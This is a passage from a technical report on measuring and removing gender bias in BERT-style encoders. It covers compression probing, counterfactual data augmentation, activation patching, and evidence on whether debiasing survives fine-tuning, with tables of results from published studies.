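Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the cost of learning it must count too. In the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks that end at positions *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on up to *n*. She sends the first block without a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, Alice uses it to encode the next block, and they retrain on everything sent so far. The total is

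*L*online = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *pᵢ*(labels *tᵢ* + 1 to *tᵢ*₊₁ | their vectors),

where *pᵢ* is the probability from the probe trained on the first *tᵢ* labels. A property that a probe can pick up from a few examples gives a short code, and one that it has to memorise gives a long code.

Voita and Titov tested this on grammatical categories such as noun and verb, using the lowest layer of ELMo. The probe was 93.7% accurate on the real categories and 96.3% on random ones, so ranking them by accuracy would give the wrong order. The code length was shorter for the real categories, at 173,000 bits compared with 302,000 for the random ones.

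Compression compares the two codes:

compression = *L*uniform / *L*online.

Suppose Alice has 1,000 gender labels and sends the first 100 without a probe, which takes 100 bits. If the probe then gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, the other 900 take about 137 bits. The total is 237 bits, and the compression is 4.2.

### Gender across the layers

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar used compression to study gender in BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and JINA Embeddings, a newer encoder popular in retrieval systems. Their texts were the 396,347 biographies in Bias in Bios, each labelled with the person's gender. For comparison, they also probed networks of the same design with random weights. (The paper defines compression as online length divided by uniform length, but its numbers follow the definition above, since higher values mean that gender is easier to read.)

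The pattern was similar in all the encoders. Compression fell through the early and middle layers until, close to the end, it was well below that of the random network. It then rose sharply and peaked in the last layer. The encoders differed more at the start, where compression was low in the smaller BERT and high in the larger one.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suggest that the early layers encode general features of language rather than gender, and that gender returns in the later layers. But each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so the gender information can't have disappeared in between. It must have been in the vectors of other tokens or in a form that was harder for the probe to detect. The rise at the end makes sense for a model trained to fill in blanks, because many of the blanks are pronouns.

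They also write that larger models tend to store more gender information. Their last-layer figures for BERT do not support this, since compression is 23.47 for the smaller version and 23.08 for the larger one.

### Compression after debiasing

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar compared two versions of the larger BERT, one pretrained with CDA and one given CDA training after pretraining. The second row of the table converts compression into the number of bits needed to encode 1,000 labels, half for women and half for men. Without the vectors, these labels would take 1,000 bits. DiFair tests word predictions and scores their gender neutrality, with 100 as the ideal score.

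| Measure | Original BERT | Pretrained with CDA | CDA added later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression, last layer | 23.08 | 11.98 | 20.34 |
| Bits per 1,000 gender labels | 43 | 83 | 49 |
| CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | 55.34 | 53.82 | 56.87 |
| StereoSet, ICAT (ideal 100) | 63.99 | 70.59 | 69.14 |
| DiFair, neutrality (ideal 100) | 58.70 | 84.26 | 84.56 |

Pretraining with CDA nearly halved the compression, but gender remained easy to predict from the vectors in every case. Even at 83 bits, the vectors reduce the number of bits needed to send the labels by more than 90%. A probe that was equally confident on every biography, and whose confidence matched its accuracy, would reach 83 bits with about 10 errors per 1,000 biographies and 43 bits with about 5.

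Applying CDA after pretraining, the most common form of intermediate training in this field, lengthened the code by only 6 bits, yet it improved the DiFair score as much as pretraining with CDA did. An encoder's word predictions can therefore change a lot while gender remains almost as easy to read from its representations.

The difference between 11.98 and 20.34 may be partly due to different random starting weights rather than the timing of CDA. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar report one value per encoder, with no measure of variation between runs.

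The other methods did little to hide gender. Dropout during pretraining lowered the larger BERT's compression, but less than CDA did. Dropout added later raised the smaller BERT's compression from 23.47 to 24.63, a difference of only 2 bits per 1,000 labels. ADELE had mixed results. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also consider Context-Debias ineffective. Its training loss applies to a chosen list of words, while a probe can use everything in a biography.

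Fine-tuning without debiasing had a much larger effect. When Zakizadeh and Pilehvar trained both sizes of BERT and RoBERTa to predict occupations from the biographies, compression fell substantially, especially in the last layers, and often below that of a random network given the same fine-tuning. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) report that RoBERTa's compression fell from 10.12 to 4.12 on the same task.

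Zakizadeh and Pilehvar infer that much of the bias in a fine-tuned system may come from the new output layer rather than the encoder. But an output layer can only use gender if the encoder's vectors contain gender or something correlated with it. A compression of 4.12 corresponds to 243 bits per 1,000 labels, so the vectors still contained plenty of gender information.

### When better predictions make a bias easier to read

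Debiasing can also make a bias easier to detect in a model's internal representations. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied shortcuts in natural language inference, not gender bias. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. This fails for "The judge thanked the surgeon" and "The surgeon thanked the judge", since neither follows from the other.

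Mendelson and Belinkov tested debiasing methods that use a weak model to learn a shortcut, then train the main model to rely less on it. They probed BERT's vectors for whether the two sentences in each example shared their words, and measured the result as compression, which is higher when the information is easier to extract. On the MNLI dataset, compression was 1.9 before fine-tuning, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning and between 3.6 and 4.9 after fine-tuning with debiasing. The model with a compression of 4.9 got 74% of the cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer right, compared with 39% for the ordinary model. Perhaps a model has to encode word overlap to avoid relying on it.

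The pattern did not always hold, as two of the debiasing methods slightly lowered compression on another dataset, SNLI. These methods also use labelled task data, unlike CDA, which lowered the compression of gender in the larger BERT. Still, Mendelson and Belinkov's results clearly show a model becoming less biased in its answers while the bias becomes easier to find in its vectors. *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, by Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues, describes a related split in large language models.

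### Is readable gender a bias?

Written as a formula, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's condition for bias in a layer is

compression in the trained encoder − compression in the random network > δ,

where δ is a threshold for which they give no value. For a debiasing method to be effective, they require that compression at every layer be no higher than in the original encoder and no more than δ above the random network's.

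For example, the sentence "She has practised surgery in Leeds for ten years" states the person's gender. Under this test, an encoder with no stereotypes about surgeons would count as biased if it encoded the word "she" much better than a random network does, which any useful encoder should. An encoder that associated surgery with men but quickly lost information about pronouns could pass.

Orgad and colleagues' figures suggest how much of the compression comes from such words. A RoBERTa with random weights had a compression of 5.61 on the biographies, enough to encode 1,000 labels in 178 bits. In another experiment, they masked the pronouns in WinoBias sentences and probed the vectors of words such as "physician" for the gender stereotypically associated with the job. The pretrained RoBERTa's compression was 0.96, compared with 10.12 on the biographies, so the probe did not help compress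 the labels. This doesn't prove that RoBERTa has no stereotypes, because the set of professions was small and the probe had to predict the stereotypical gender of professions it had not seen.

The definition also doesn't match the purpose of CDA, which is to separate gender from occupation, not to remove from the encoder's representations the information that a particular surgeon is "she". A compression of 20.34 after CDA is therefore weak evidence that CDA failed. A fairer test would delete names, pronouns and other gendered words from the biographies before probing, then check whether CDA made gender harder to infer from the remaining text.

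A model can also hold information that it doesn't use. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a property was the same in every example, making it useless for the task. Probes could still learn to read that property from the models' vectors. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports that a probe on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot model, could identify the gender of the name at the end of a message with about 72% accuracy, but the names had no effect on the model's responses.

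### Finding the gender information that a model uses

To learn whether a model uses gender, researchers have to change the information inside it and see whether the output changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar and colleagues, 2020) does this by removing a property from the vectors. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) breaks the test into four questions:

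1. Do the vectors contain the property?
2. Does the model do worse when the researcher removes it?
3. Is the drop larger than after removing the same amount of random information?
4. Does adding the property back restore most of the performance?

The third question matters because removing anything from a vector may do some damage. With a system that predicts occupations from biographies, a researcher could remove gender from the biographies' vectors and count how many female surgeons the system then labels correctly. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar did not run such a test.

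Activation patching replaces information instead of removing it. The researcher runs a model on two texts that differ in the property being studied and copies part of its internal state from one run to the other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that this tests whether the copied part is enough to produce the behaviour.

Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, used patching to look for the source of gender bias in GPT-2's smallest version. They examined its 144 attention heads, the units that carry information from one token to another. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 tends to continue with "she". Chintam and colleagues replaced one head's output with its output for "The man said that", then measured the change in

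*b* = *P*(anti-stereotypical pronoun) / *P*(stereotypical pronoun).

If "he" has a probability of 0.1 and "she" 0.4, *b*, the ratio of the two, is 0.25. If patching a head raises the probability of "he" to 0.2 and leaves "she" at 0.4, *b* doubles to 0.5, so that head has a large effect on the choice of pronoun.

Chintam and colleagues compared this method with two others that also swap internal states but search for groups of components. Five heads appeared in the top ten of all three methods, and most of the heads they found were in the last layers. They then trained only the selected heads on text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. Training the ten heads from their own search method reduced the share of CrowS-Pairs items on which GPT-2 preferred the stereotype from 0.58 to 0.55. Training ten random heads did not reduce it. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts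 text, rose by 17.5% when they trained the ten selected heads and by 44% when they trained the whole model.

However, the same heads made little difference on WinoBias, where training all the attention weights in the last four layers worked better. Earlier researchers who searched GPT-2 using pronoun-resolution sentences found the important heads in the middle layers. The location of the important heads therefore seems to depend on the test sentences, and a model's gender bias may not be in any single place.

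Replacing "nurse" with "man" is also a problem because "man" means a male person. The search can therefore pick out heads that carry any information about gender, including what a model needs to choose the right pronoun for a man. The relevant heads may also be elsewhere in BERT, since GPT-2 is a decoder and BERT is an encoder.

### The case for removing gender anyway

The main argument for erasing gender information from an encoder is that its publisher can't know what others will build on it, and information that one system ignores may influence another. Orgad and colleagues found that retraining only the output layer of a debiased occupation classifier on ordinary data brought much of the bias back. The correlation between the classifier's gender gaps and the share of women in each occupation rose from 0.32 to 0.70.

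*The Birth of Bias* (2022) argues that debiasing a model's internal representations would probably help with many tasks, but only if they affect the model's behaviour. Erasing gender information also worsens performance on tasks that depend on it, such as resolving pronouns. For ranking résumés, an engineer could instead delete names and pronouns from the text and leave the encoder unchanged.

But deleting those words may not be enough. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, point out that a résumé classifier can discriminate without explicit mention of gender, by learning from past decisions to prefer words more typical of men. They tested whether such associations survive in two kinds of debiased word vectors. Hard-Debiased vectors are made with Bolukbasi and colleagues' method, which subtracts the gender direction. GN-GloVe trains vectors to concentrate gender in a single number,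 which users can drop.

Gonen and Goldberg selected the 500 words with the strongest female association and the 500 with the strongest male association, as measured before debiasing, leaving out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. They clustered the words' vectors into two groups without using the gender labels. In a separate test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly associated words and tested it on 4,000 others. Random guessing would give about 50% accuracy in both tests.

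| Vectors | Clusters match gender, before | After debiasing | Classifier accuracy, before | After debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-Debiased | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| GN-GloVe | 100% | 85.6% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

The associations remain because debiasing changes a word's relation to "he" and "she" but barely changes its relation to other words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

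The clustering of these words by gender is better evidence of lingering stereotypes than a probe that can detect "she" in a biography, because almost none of the words state anyone's gender. But the clusters may partly reflect topics. The words with the strongest associations include "breastfeeding" and "diets" on one side and "teammates" and "rookie" on the other. "Nurse" and "caregiver" would be close together even in perfectly balanced text, because both involve looking after people. The match between clusters and gender therefore probably overstates how much gender bias remains, although a résumé classifier that relies on those clusters could still discriminate.

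These were fixed word vectors, so the percentages do not apply directly to BERT, although the explanation might. CDA balances how often each occupation appears with "he" and "she", but it does not stop "nurse" from appearing near "caregiver".

### What two-dimensional plots can show

Papers on debiasing often include plots in which each dot is a word or sentence and the colour shows its gender. Gonen and Goldberg used t-SNE, a method that tries to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours, to plot their 1,000 words before and after debiasing. If sentences about women and men form two separate clouds, gender probably strongly influences how the encoder arranges them.

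A plot coloured by gender can look mixed even when the vectors still encode gender. Each vector in BERT's smaller version has 768 numbers, but a plot has only two dimensions. Suppose women's and men's sentences lie one unit apart in one direction, with a spread of 0.1 within each group, while differences in topic spread them over ten units in two other directions. A plot of the two widest directions would show the two groups completely mixed, but a probe could separate them almost perfectly. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) found that BERT spreads gender over several dimensions and has no single "gender unit", so a plot can easily miss part of it.

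t-SNE has further limits. The distances between its clusters and the sizes of the clusters are unreliable, and the picture can change with the settings or the random starting point. Two clouds that move closer together after intermediate training may be an effect of the plotting method. The choice of points matters as well. Gonen and Goldberg plotted the most strongly associated words, which separate more clearly than a random sample of the vocabulary would. A claim that debiasing has mixed the two groups needs a measurement on the full vectors, such as compression or the match between clusters and gender.

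## What remains after fine-tuning for a task

A debiased encoder is useful mainly if the systems that people build on it treat women and men more equally. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, use the name "bias transfer hypothesis" for the theory that stereotypes in a pretrained model carry over into the fine-tuned system and cause harm there. Intermediate training relies on a slightly different claim, that reducing bias in the encoder reduces bias in the fine-tuned system. If *B*(*E*, *D*) is the average bias of systems fine-tuned from encoder *E* on task data *D*, the claim is that

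*B*(original encoder, *D*) − *B*(debiased encoder, *D*) > 0.

An encoder can pass its bias on to the fine-tuned system, but removing the bias from the encoder may not remove it from the system. Suppose the encoder and the task data both associate surgeons with men, and either one is enough to bias the system. Debiasing only the encoder then leaves the system biased, because it still learns the association from the task data.

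### What a fair test needs

Both encoders need the same task data, the same fine-tuning settings and several random seeds, because bias scores can vary widely between fine-tuning runs of one encoder. The ideal control is an encoder given the same amount of extra training on unswapped text.

A useful test also reports accuracy and compares the debiased encoder with a simpler remedy, swapping the gendered words in the task data. None of the experiments below meets all these conditions for an encoder trained further on balanced text.

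### Evidence that a repair can carry over

The most favourable evidence comes from *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, by Jin, Barbieri and colleagues. They first fine-tuned RoBERTa on a labelled task while reducing bias, then discarded the output layer and fine-tuned the encoder on new data without any further steps to reduce bias. The experiments covered hate speech, toxic language, occupations and pronoun resolution.

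They used two methods in the first stage. One penalises the model for relying on particular words:

loss = task loss + α Σ φ(*w*, *x*)²,

where φ(*w*, *x*) is the change in the prediction when word *w* is removed from text *x*, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If deleting "Muslim" from "I am a Muslim" makes the predicted probability of hate speech drop sharply, the penalty is large. This method did not work for gender, so for biographies they used adversarial training against a classifier that predicts gender.

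In the table, the middle column of scores is for the control, an encoder that went through the first stage without debiasing. Lower scores are better except in the last row.

| First task → final task | Measure | No first stage | First stage, no debiasing | First stage with debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies → other biographies | True positive rate gap, points | 13.83 | 12.59 | 11.99 |
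| Biographies → pronoun resolution | WinoBias F1 difference | 8.04 | 10.54 | 9.27 |
| Gab posts → other Gab posts | False alarms, uneven across groups | 21.50 | 17.67 | 10.02 |
| Stormfront posts → Gab posts | False alarms, uneven across groups | 20.01 | 14.00 | 12.23 |
| Gab posts → Stormfront posts | False alarms, uneven across groups | 11.51 | 8.26 | 6.86 |
| Tweets → other tweets | Accuracy on harmless tweets in African American English, % | 78.77 | 78.98 | 81.24 |

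Debiasing worked most clearly on hate speech from the social network Gab, where the score fell from 17.67 to 10.02. The results for gender are much weaker. On biographies, debiasing lowered the gap by only 0.6 points compared with the control, which is about the standard deviation between runs (0.5). Adversarial training during the final fine-tuning worked better, lowering the gap to 9.61.

On pronoun resolution, the first stage made the bias worse, and debiasing removed about half of that increase. This is evidence that some of the debiasing survived fine-tuning, but the system was still more biased than one fine-tuned from ordinary RoBERTa, so a developer would have done better to skip the first stage.

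Jin and colleagues also examined why debiasing might last. For hate speech, debiasing reduced both the model's reliance on the names of groups and the gradient of φ, which indicates how quickly that reliance would change with further training. Both stayed low throughout the final fine-tuning.

These experiments used labelled tasks, and their methods acted directly on a classifier's decisions or on the vectors it reads. Intermediate training on balanced text acts on masked-word predictions, which are further from what a classifier does. The results therefore show that a repair can survive fine-tuning, but they do not establish that one made by intermediate training will.

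### Evidence that it often does not

Steed and colleagues tested the hypothesis by changing RoBERTa before fine-tuning and checking whether the fine-tuned system's bias changed too. They used two tasks. The first was to predict which of 28 occupations a person had from a biography with the pronouns removed, and they measured bias as the true positive rate for women divided by the rate for men. The second was to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, and they measured bias by the errors on comments that mention groups such as gay or Jewish people.

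Researchers applied Sent-Debias, which subtracts a gender direction from the vectors, at strengths up to 50 times the standard setting. The treatment lowered the encoder's log probability bias score, but the fine-tuned system still recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones. Across all occupations, the system's biases with the strongest treatment correlated at 0.96 with its biases without it. The result for surgeons suggests that the gaps did not shrink much, which the correlation alone cannot show because it could be near 1 even if every gap had halved.

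Another experiment replaced all of RoBERTa's weights with random ones before fine-tuning it on the biographies. This network was less accurate than the pretrained model (80.4% against 86.3%), but the two models' biases had a correlation of 0.93. The task data alone were therefore enough to produce nearly the same pattern of bias.

To compare the two sources of bias, Steed and colleagues fitted the equation

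log(TPR of women / TPR of men) = β₀ + β₁ × encoder's lean towards "she" + β₂ × share of women in the task data,

with further terms for the sentence templates and the versions of the model. Across all their pretrained models, β₁ was −0.018 and β₂ was 0.633. Raising the share of women in an occupation by 10 percentage points went with a 6.5% higher ratio. Changing the encoder's lean by 0.3, about as much as debiasing did for nurses, went with a difference of only 0.5%, and in the opposite direction to the one the hypothesis predicts.

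This experiment is limited evidence about balanced text for two reasons. Sent-Debias changes an encoder's output without retraining the encoder, so a different debiasing method might have a longer-lasting effect. The biographies also had their pronouns removed, so the system had little opportunity to use the link between "she" and "surgeon", which balanced text changes most directly.

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn’t enough!*, came closer to testing intermediate training. They trained each of seven versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT further on news commentary in three ways, using gender-swapped text (CDA), higher dropout or Context-Debias. All three methods generally lowered the encoders' bias on word prediction tests. After fine-tuning, most of the debiased encoders still showed less bias than the originals on gendered STS-B, but bias tended to increase on Bias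 in Bios and Bias-NLI.

Kaneko and colleagues also measured bias every 500 steps during fine-tuning for two of the encoders. It rose in both the original and the debiased versions, and they conclude that the models relearned the biases. But some rise would occur even if the encoder did not change. A new output layer starts with random weights and predicts hardly any occupations correctly, so the gap between women and men can only appear as the layer learns the task. The better evidence for relearning is that the debiased versions were sometimes more biased than the originals at the same step.

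*How Far Can It Go?* (Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues, 2023) gives exact figures for a similar comparison. The study used the larger versions of BERT and ALBERT to predict 14 occupations, the seven with the highest share of women and the seven with the highest share of men. Its CDA encoders were those that Webster and colleagues had pretrained from scratch on balanced text, which should be a more thorough treatment than a short extra stage.

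CDA lowered BERT's log probability bias score from 1.30 to 0.41, but the true positive rate gap after fine-tuning hardly changed, from 0.135 to 0.132. For ALBERT, the gap rose slightly, from 0.138 to 0.142. Context-Debias and Sent-Debias did no better, with gaps between 0.132 and 0.145.

CDA removed much of the gender stereotype from the ALBERT encoder, but the fine-tuned system was no fairer. To measure the stereotype in the encoders, Tokpo and colleagues trained a classifier to tell words like "she" from words like "he" by their vectors, then applied it to stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer" in sentences without any listed gendered words. The classifier's predictions matched the stereotype for 83% of ALBERT's vectors before CDA and 63% after, where chance would be about 50%. For BERT, the figure fell only from 78% to 75%.

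These experiments would have shown a reduction large enough to solve the problem, but they could have missed a small one. The gaps varied by 0.02 or 0.03 between the ten splits of the data, so a true reduction of 0.01 might not have been visible.

### The same bias in the task data

Task data can create a bias in a system whose encoder had none. Suppose a set of biographies has equal numbers of surgeons and physicians, and 15% of the surgeons and half of the physicians are women. If a biography fits both jobs equally well apart from signs of gender, Bayes' rule gives

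*P*(surgeon | woman) = 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.50) ≈ 0.23,

*P*(surgeon | man) = 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.50) ≈ 0.63.

The most accurate classifier would label the man a surgeon and the woman a physician. Its output layer can learn to do this from the labels if the vectors contain some information about gender, and the vectors of an encoder trained on balanced text still do.

Kaneko and colleagues suggest that the male skew of the task data explains why their results differed between tasks. Male words outnumber female ones by 1.6 to 1 in STS-B, 1.7 to 1 in Bias in Bios and 2.5 to 1 in MNLI, the dataset they used for Bias-NLI. The number of encoders whose bias increased follows the same order, but with only three datasets, the orders would match by chance one time in six. A dataset can also contain more male words without associating men with a particular job or label.

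The amount of training data is an equally good explanation, because it follows the same order. STS-B has 5,700 training examples, Bias in Bios 251,000 and MNLI 392,700. More examples usually mean more updates, and so more chances to undo the debiasing. ADELE lost most of its advantage on Bias-NLI as the task data grew, which supports this explanation.

### How far the weights move

Freezing the encoder, which should protect the repair if fine-tuning overwrites it, helped in only one of the three experiments where Jin and colleagues tried it. When they moved from Stormfront to Gab posts, the unevenness of false alarms fell from 12.23 to 7.82 with a frozen encoder. In the other direction it rose from 6.86 to 8.24. On tweets, accuracy on harmless African American English fell from 81.24% to 64.80%, and task accuracy fell from 91.20% to 83.25%. They suggest that a frozen encoder is less able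 to adapt, so the system relies on simple but misleading patterns.

Prompting adapts a model without changing its weights. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* (2024) found that the original biases of decoders such as Mistral carried over when the models were adapted this way, in contrast to the earlier results on fine-tuning. This difference would make sense if fine-tuning data normally replace much of what the model learned before, although decoders and encoders also differ in other ways.

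Embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search, may be closer to the prompting case. Many search systems use such a model without further training and rank documents by the similarity of their vectors to the query's. A repair would therefore stay in place, but so would any bias it missed. The fine-tuning experiments on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT do not test this use, and their figures may not apply to newer encoders trained on far more text.

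### Whether the task depends on gendered words

MABEL helped much more on WinoBias than on Bias in Bios. One reason may be that the paired sentences in WinoBias differ only in the pronoun, whereas biographies of women and men may also differ in the schools, specialities and achievements they mention.

Tokpo and colleagues' results help to separate these effects. Besides the gap in true positive rates, they measured how much a prediction changes when someone swaps the gendered words in a biography:

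CF = average of | *P*(occupation | biography) − *P*(occupation | swapped biography) |.

The ordinary BERT had a CF of 0.051. Fine-tuning on biographies and their gender-swapped copies reduced this to 0.008, so the system's predictions almost stopped depending on the words on the list. Yet the true positive rate gap fell only from 0.135 to 0.122. Sent-Debias had a similar effect, with a CF of 0.007 and a gap of 0.132. Most of the gap must therefore come from something other than the listed words, which helps explain why swapping those words in an encoder's training text does so little for this task.

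### Changing the task data

Balancing the task data by gender barely changed the system's biases when Steed and colleagues tried it. They removed biographies from the larger gender in each occupation until women and men were equally common. In the surgeon example, gender should then no longer help the system predict the occupation, but the biases after balancing had a correlation of 0.94 with the original ones. Steed and colleagues suggest that equal numbers do not change the contexts in which words appear.

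Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of this experiment with BERT and also found that equal numbers did not help. Removing "proxy" words, which indicate gender indirectly, worked better. They searched for common words whose vectors were close to those of "he" or "she", deleted the top 75 from the biographies and fine-tuned BERT again. The bias fell in every occupation.

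The paper's evidence doesn't fully support its title. Baksi and colleagues tested encoders with random weights and with added noise, but no debiased encoders. They also write in the abstract that even slight changes to how often words occur together in the task data have a significant effect, which conflicts with their own finding on equal numbers.

Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don’t Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, choose proxy words by how often they occur with pronouns. For a word *w* and a group of pronouns *a*, they calculate

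nPMI(*w*, *a*) = log [*P*(*w*, *a*) / (*P*(*w*) *P*(*a*))] / [−log *P*(*w*, *a*)],

which is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if they always occur together. If "husband" appears in 2% of biographies, "she" in 50% and both in 1.8%, the score is about 0.15. They replace every word above a chosen threshold with a blank before fine-tuning. The table gives BERT's averages over five seeds.

| Words hidden in the task data | Accuracy, % | Bias in Bios, RMS gap |
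|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 0.145 |
| Gendered words only | 85.9 | 0.103 |
| Gendered words and proxies | 84.4 | 0.088 |
| A random 30% of all words | 85.4 | 0.110 |

Hiding proxies cut the gap by about 40% but lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. For models, the gap fell from about 36 points to 12. But hiding words at random achieved more than half of the overall reduction. Random hiding covers some gendered words and proxies, and it may also stop the system from relying heavily on any single word. The choice of words still clearly mattered, because hiding only the gendered ones did better than hiding a random 30% and barely lowered accuracy.

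### Treating the encoder and the task data together

Steed and colleagues' experiment on toxic comments suggests a reason to treat both the pretrained encoder and the fine-tuning data. They deleted every comment that mentioned the groups they were studying, then compared the system's biases with those of the ordinary one. The correlation was still 0.93, so the bias could come from the pretrained encoder without those comments. When they kept all the comments but started from random weights, the correlation was 0.64. The original pattern disappeared only when they removed both sources, which lowered the correlation to 0.09.

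Random weights are not a practical remedy, but Tokpo and colleagues also tested a realistic combination by fine-tuning the CDA encoders on task data plus gender-swapped copies of it. For their second task, detecting toxic comments about women and men, the table gives the gap in false positive rates, where the false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that the system labels toxic.

| Encoder, task and measure | Neither treated | CDA encoder only | Swapped task data only | Both |
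|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, occupations, true positive gap | 0.135 | 0.132 | 0.122 | 0.116 |
| ALBERT, occupations, true positive gap | 0.138 | 0.142 | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| BERT, toxic comments, false positive gap | 0.118 | 0.114 | 0.065 | 0.038 |
| ALBERT, toxic comments, false positive gap | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.029 | 0.038 |

Swapping the task data reduced bias more than the CDA encoder did in all four rows. On occupations, adding the CDA encoder lowered the gap by a further 0.006 for both models, which is less than the variation of 0.01 to 0.03 between splits. On toxic comments, the combination was better than swapping alone for BERT but worse for ALBERT. Tokpo and colleagues recommend combining the two treatments, but these figures give much stronger support for swapping the task data than for adding a debiased encoder.

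Jin and colleagues also had mixed results when they reduced bias in both stages. Compared with reducing bias only in the final stage, using a debiased encoder lowered the unevenness of false alarms from 4.20 to 3.36 for Gab posts but raised it from 3.80 to 4.53 for Stormfront posts.

Each team has to swap the gendered words in its own task data. This requires only a list of those words, not gender labels, so a team that can use a debiased encoder can usually do it too.

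## Whether encoder scores predict bias in tasks

Testing an encoder on Bias in Bios requires labelled biographies and several fine-tuning runs, while a CrowS-Pairs score requires only the encoder and 262 pairs of sentences. Picking the encoder with the best intrinsic score would let a developer skip the fine-tuning, but this works only if encoders with better intrinsic scores also tend to produce less biased systems.

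Whether encoder scores predict bias in tasks is a separate question from whether a reduction in an encoder's bias lasts through fine-tuning. Suppose three published encoders have CrowS-Pairs scores of 52, 56 and 60, and the systems built on them have true positive rate gaps of 10, 12 and 14 points. Across these three encoders, the score predicts the gap perfectly. Intermediate training might still lower the third encoder's score to 52 and leave its gap at 14, if it changed the word predictions but not whatever causes the gap. It could also cut every gap by two points even if encoder scores were useless for ranking encoders by their gaps.

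### What a correlation across models can show

Researchers usually score a set of models on both measures and calculate the correlation. Pearson's *r* is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear relation. Spearman's ρ uses only the order of the models, which is what matters to someone choosing among them. For *n* models without ties,

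ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)],

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks.

With few models, chance alone often produces a high correlation. To be statistically significant at the 5% level, Pearson's *r* must exceed about 0.46 with 19 models and about 0.58 with 12.

Noise in the tests has the opposite effect and pulls correlations towards zero. If the reliability of a test is the share of its variation between models that reflects lasting differences and not chance, then

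observed *r* ≈ true *r* × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

If both measures have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as 0.4. A weak measured correlation may therefore reflect a real relationship, but the noisy score is still of little help to a developer who has nothing else.

Mismatched word lists also weaken correlations. A vector test might compare mathematics words with art words while the downstream task is about physicians and secretaries, and a model can have one of these stereotypes without the other.

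### Five encoders in four orders

He et al. compared MABEL with other methods and reported intrinsic and downstream scores for five versions of BERT. The table ranks the versions from least biased (1) to most biased (5), using the distance from 50 for CrowS-Pairs and the overall gap for Bias in Bios.

| Encoder | CrowS-Pairs, distance from 50 | CrowS-Pairs rank | Bias in Bios rank | WinoBias type 1 rank | WinoBias type 2 rank |
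|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MABEL | 0.76 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairFil | 0.97 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Sent-Debias | 2.29 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| BERT | 7.25 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Context-Debias | 8.01 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| ρ with CrowS-Pairs | | | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

For Bias in Bios, the squared differences in rank add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. These correlations were calculated for this report from He and colleagues' scores and do not appear in their paper.

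Five models give only weak evidence that CrowS-Pairs scores predict bias on Bias in Bios. If the two were unrelated, 14 of the 120 possible orderings of the models would still give a correlation of at least 0.70, a chance of about 12%. The correlation also falls to 0.36 when the RMS gap replaces the overall gap as the summary of bias.

Leaving out a single encoder has an even larger effect. Without MABEL, the two WinoBias correlations become −0.40 and −0.80. Without FairFil, all three correlations are 0.40, because the downstream tests then rank the other four encoders in the same order. There is a good reason to leave out FairFil, since its prediction layer no longer worked properly, which is probably why its CrowS-Pairs score was close to 50.

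MABEL had the best CrowS-Pairs score and was also the best on all three downstream measures. But Context-Debias, which had the worst CrowS-Pairs score of the five, came second on both types of WinoBias.

### Fixed word vectors and the choice of words

The largest experiments on this question used fixed word vectors, which are easy to produce in many versions. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) compared scores on WEAT, the association test that SEAT extends, with bias in systems for pronoun resolution and hate speech detection. They trained hundreds of models using word2vec and fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from fragments of the word.

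The researchers made some word vectors less stereotypical and others more so, to get a wide range of bias. They did this either by removing selected sentences from the training text or by moving the finished vectors for words such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or farther apart. They measured downstream bias as gaps in recall (the true positive rate) and in precision (the share of a system's positive answers that are correct).

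No correlation held across all the conditions. For pronoun resolution, WEAT correlated moderately and positively with both gaps for word2vec vectors but not for fastText vectors. For English hate speech detection, the correlation with the recall gap was positive among vectors altered after training and negative among those trained on altered text, so the combined data showed no relationship. In Spanish, neither gender bias nor bias against migrants showed a positive correlation overall.

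The systems used frozen vectors, so training on the task could not change what WEAT had measured. This should have made it easier to predict task bias from WEAT scores than it is when fine-tuning changes the encoder.
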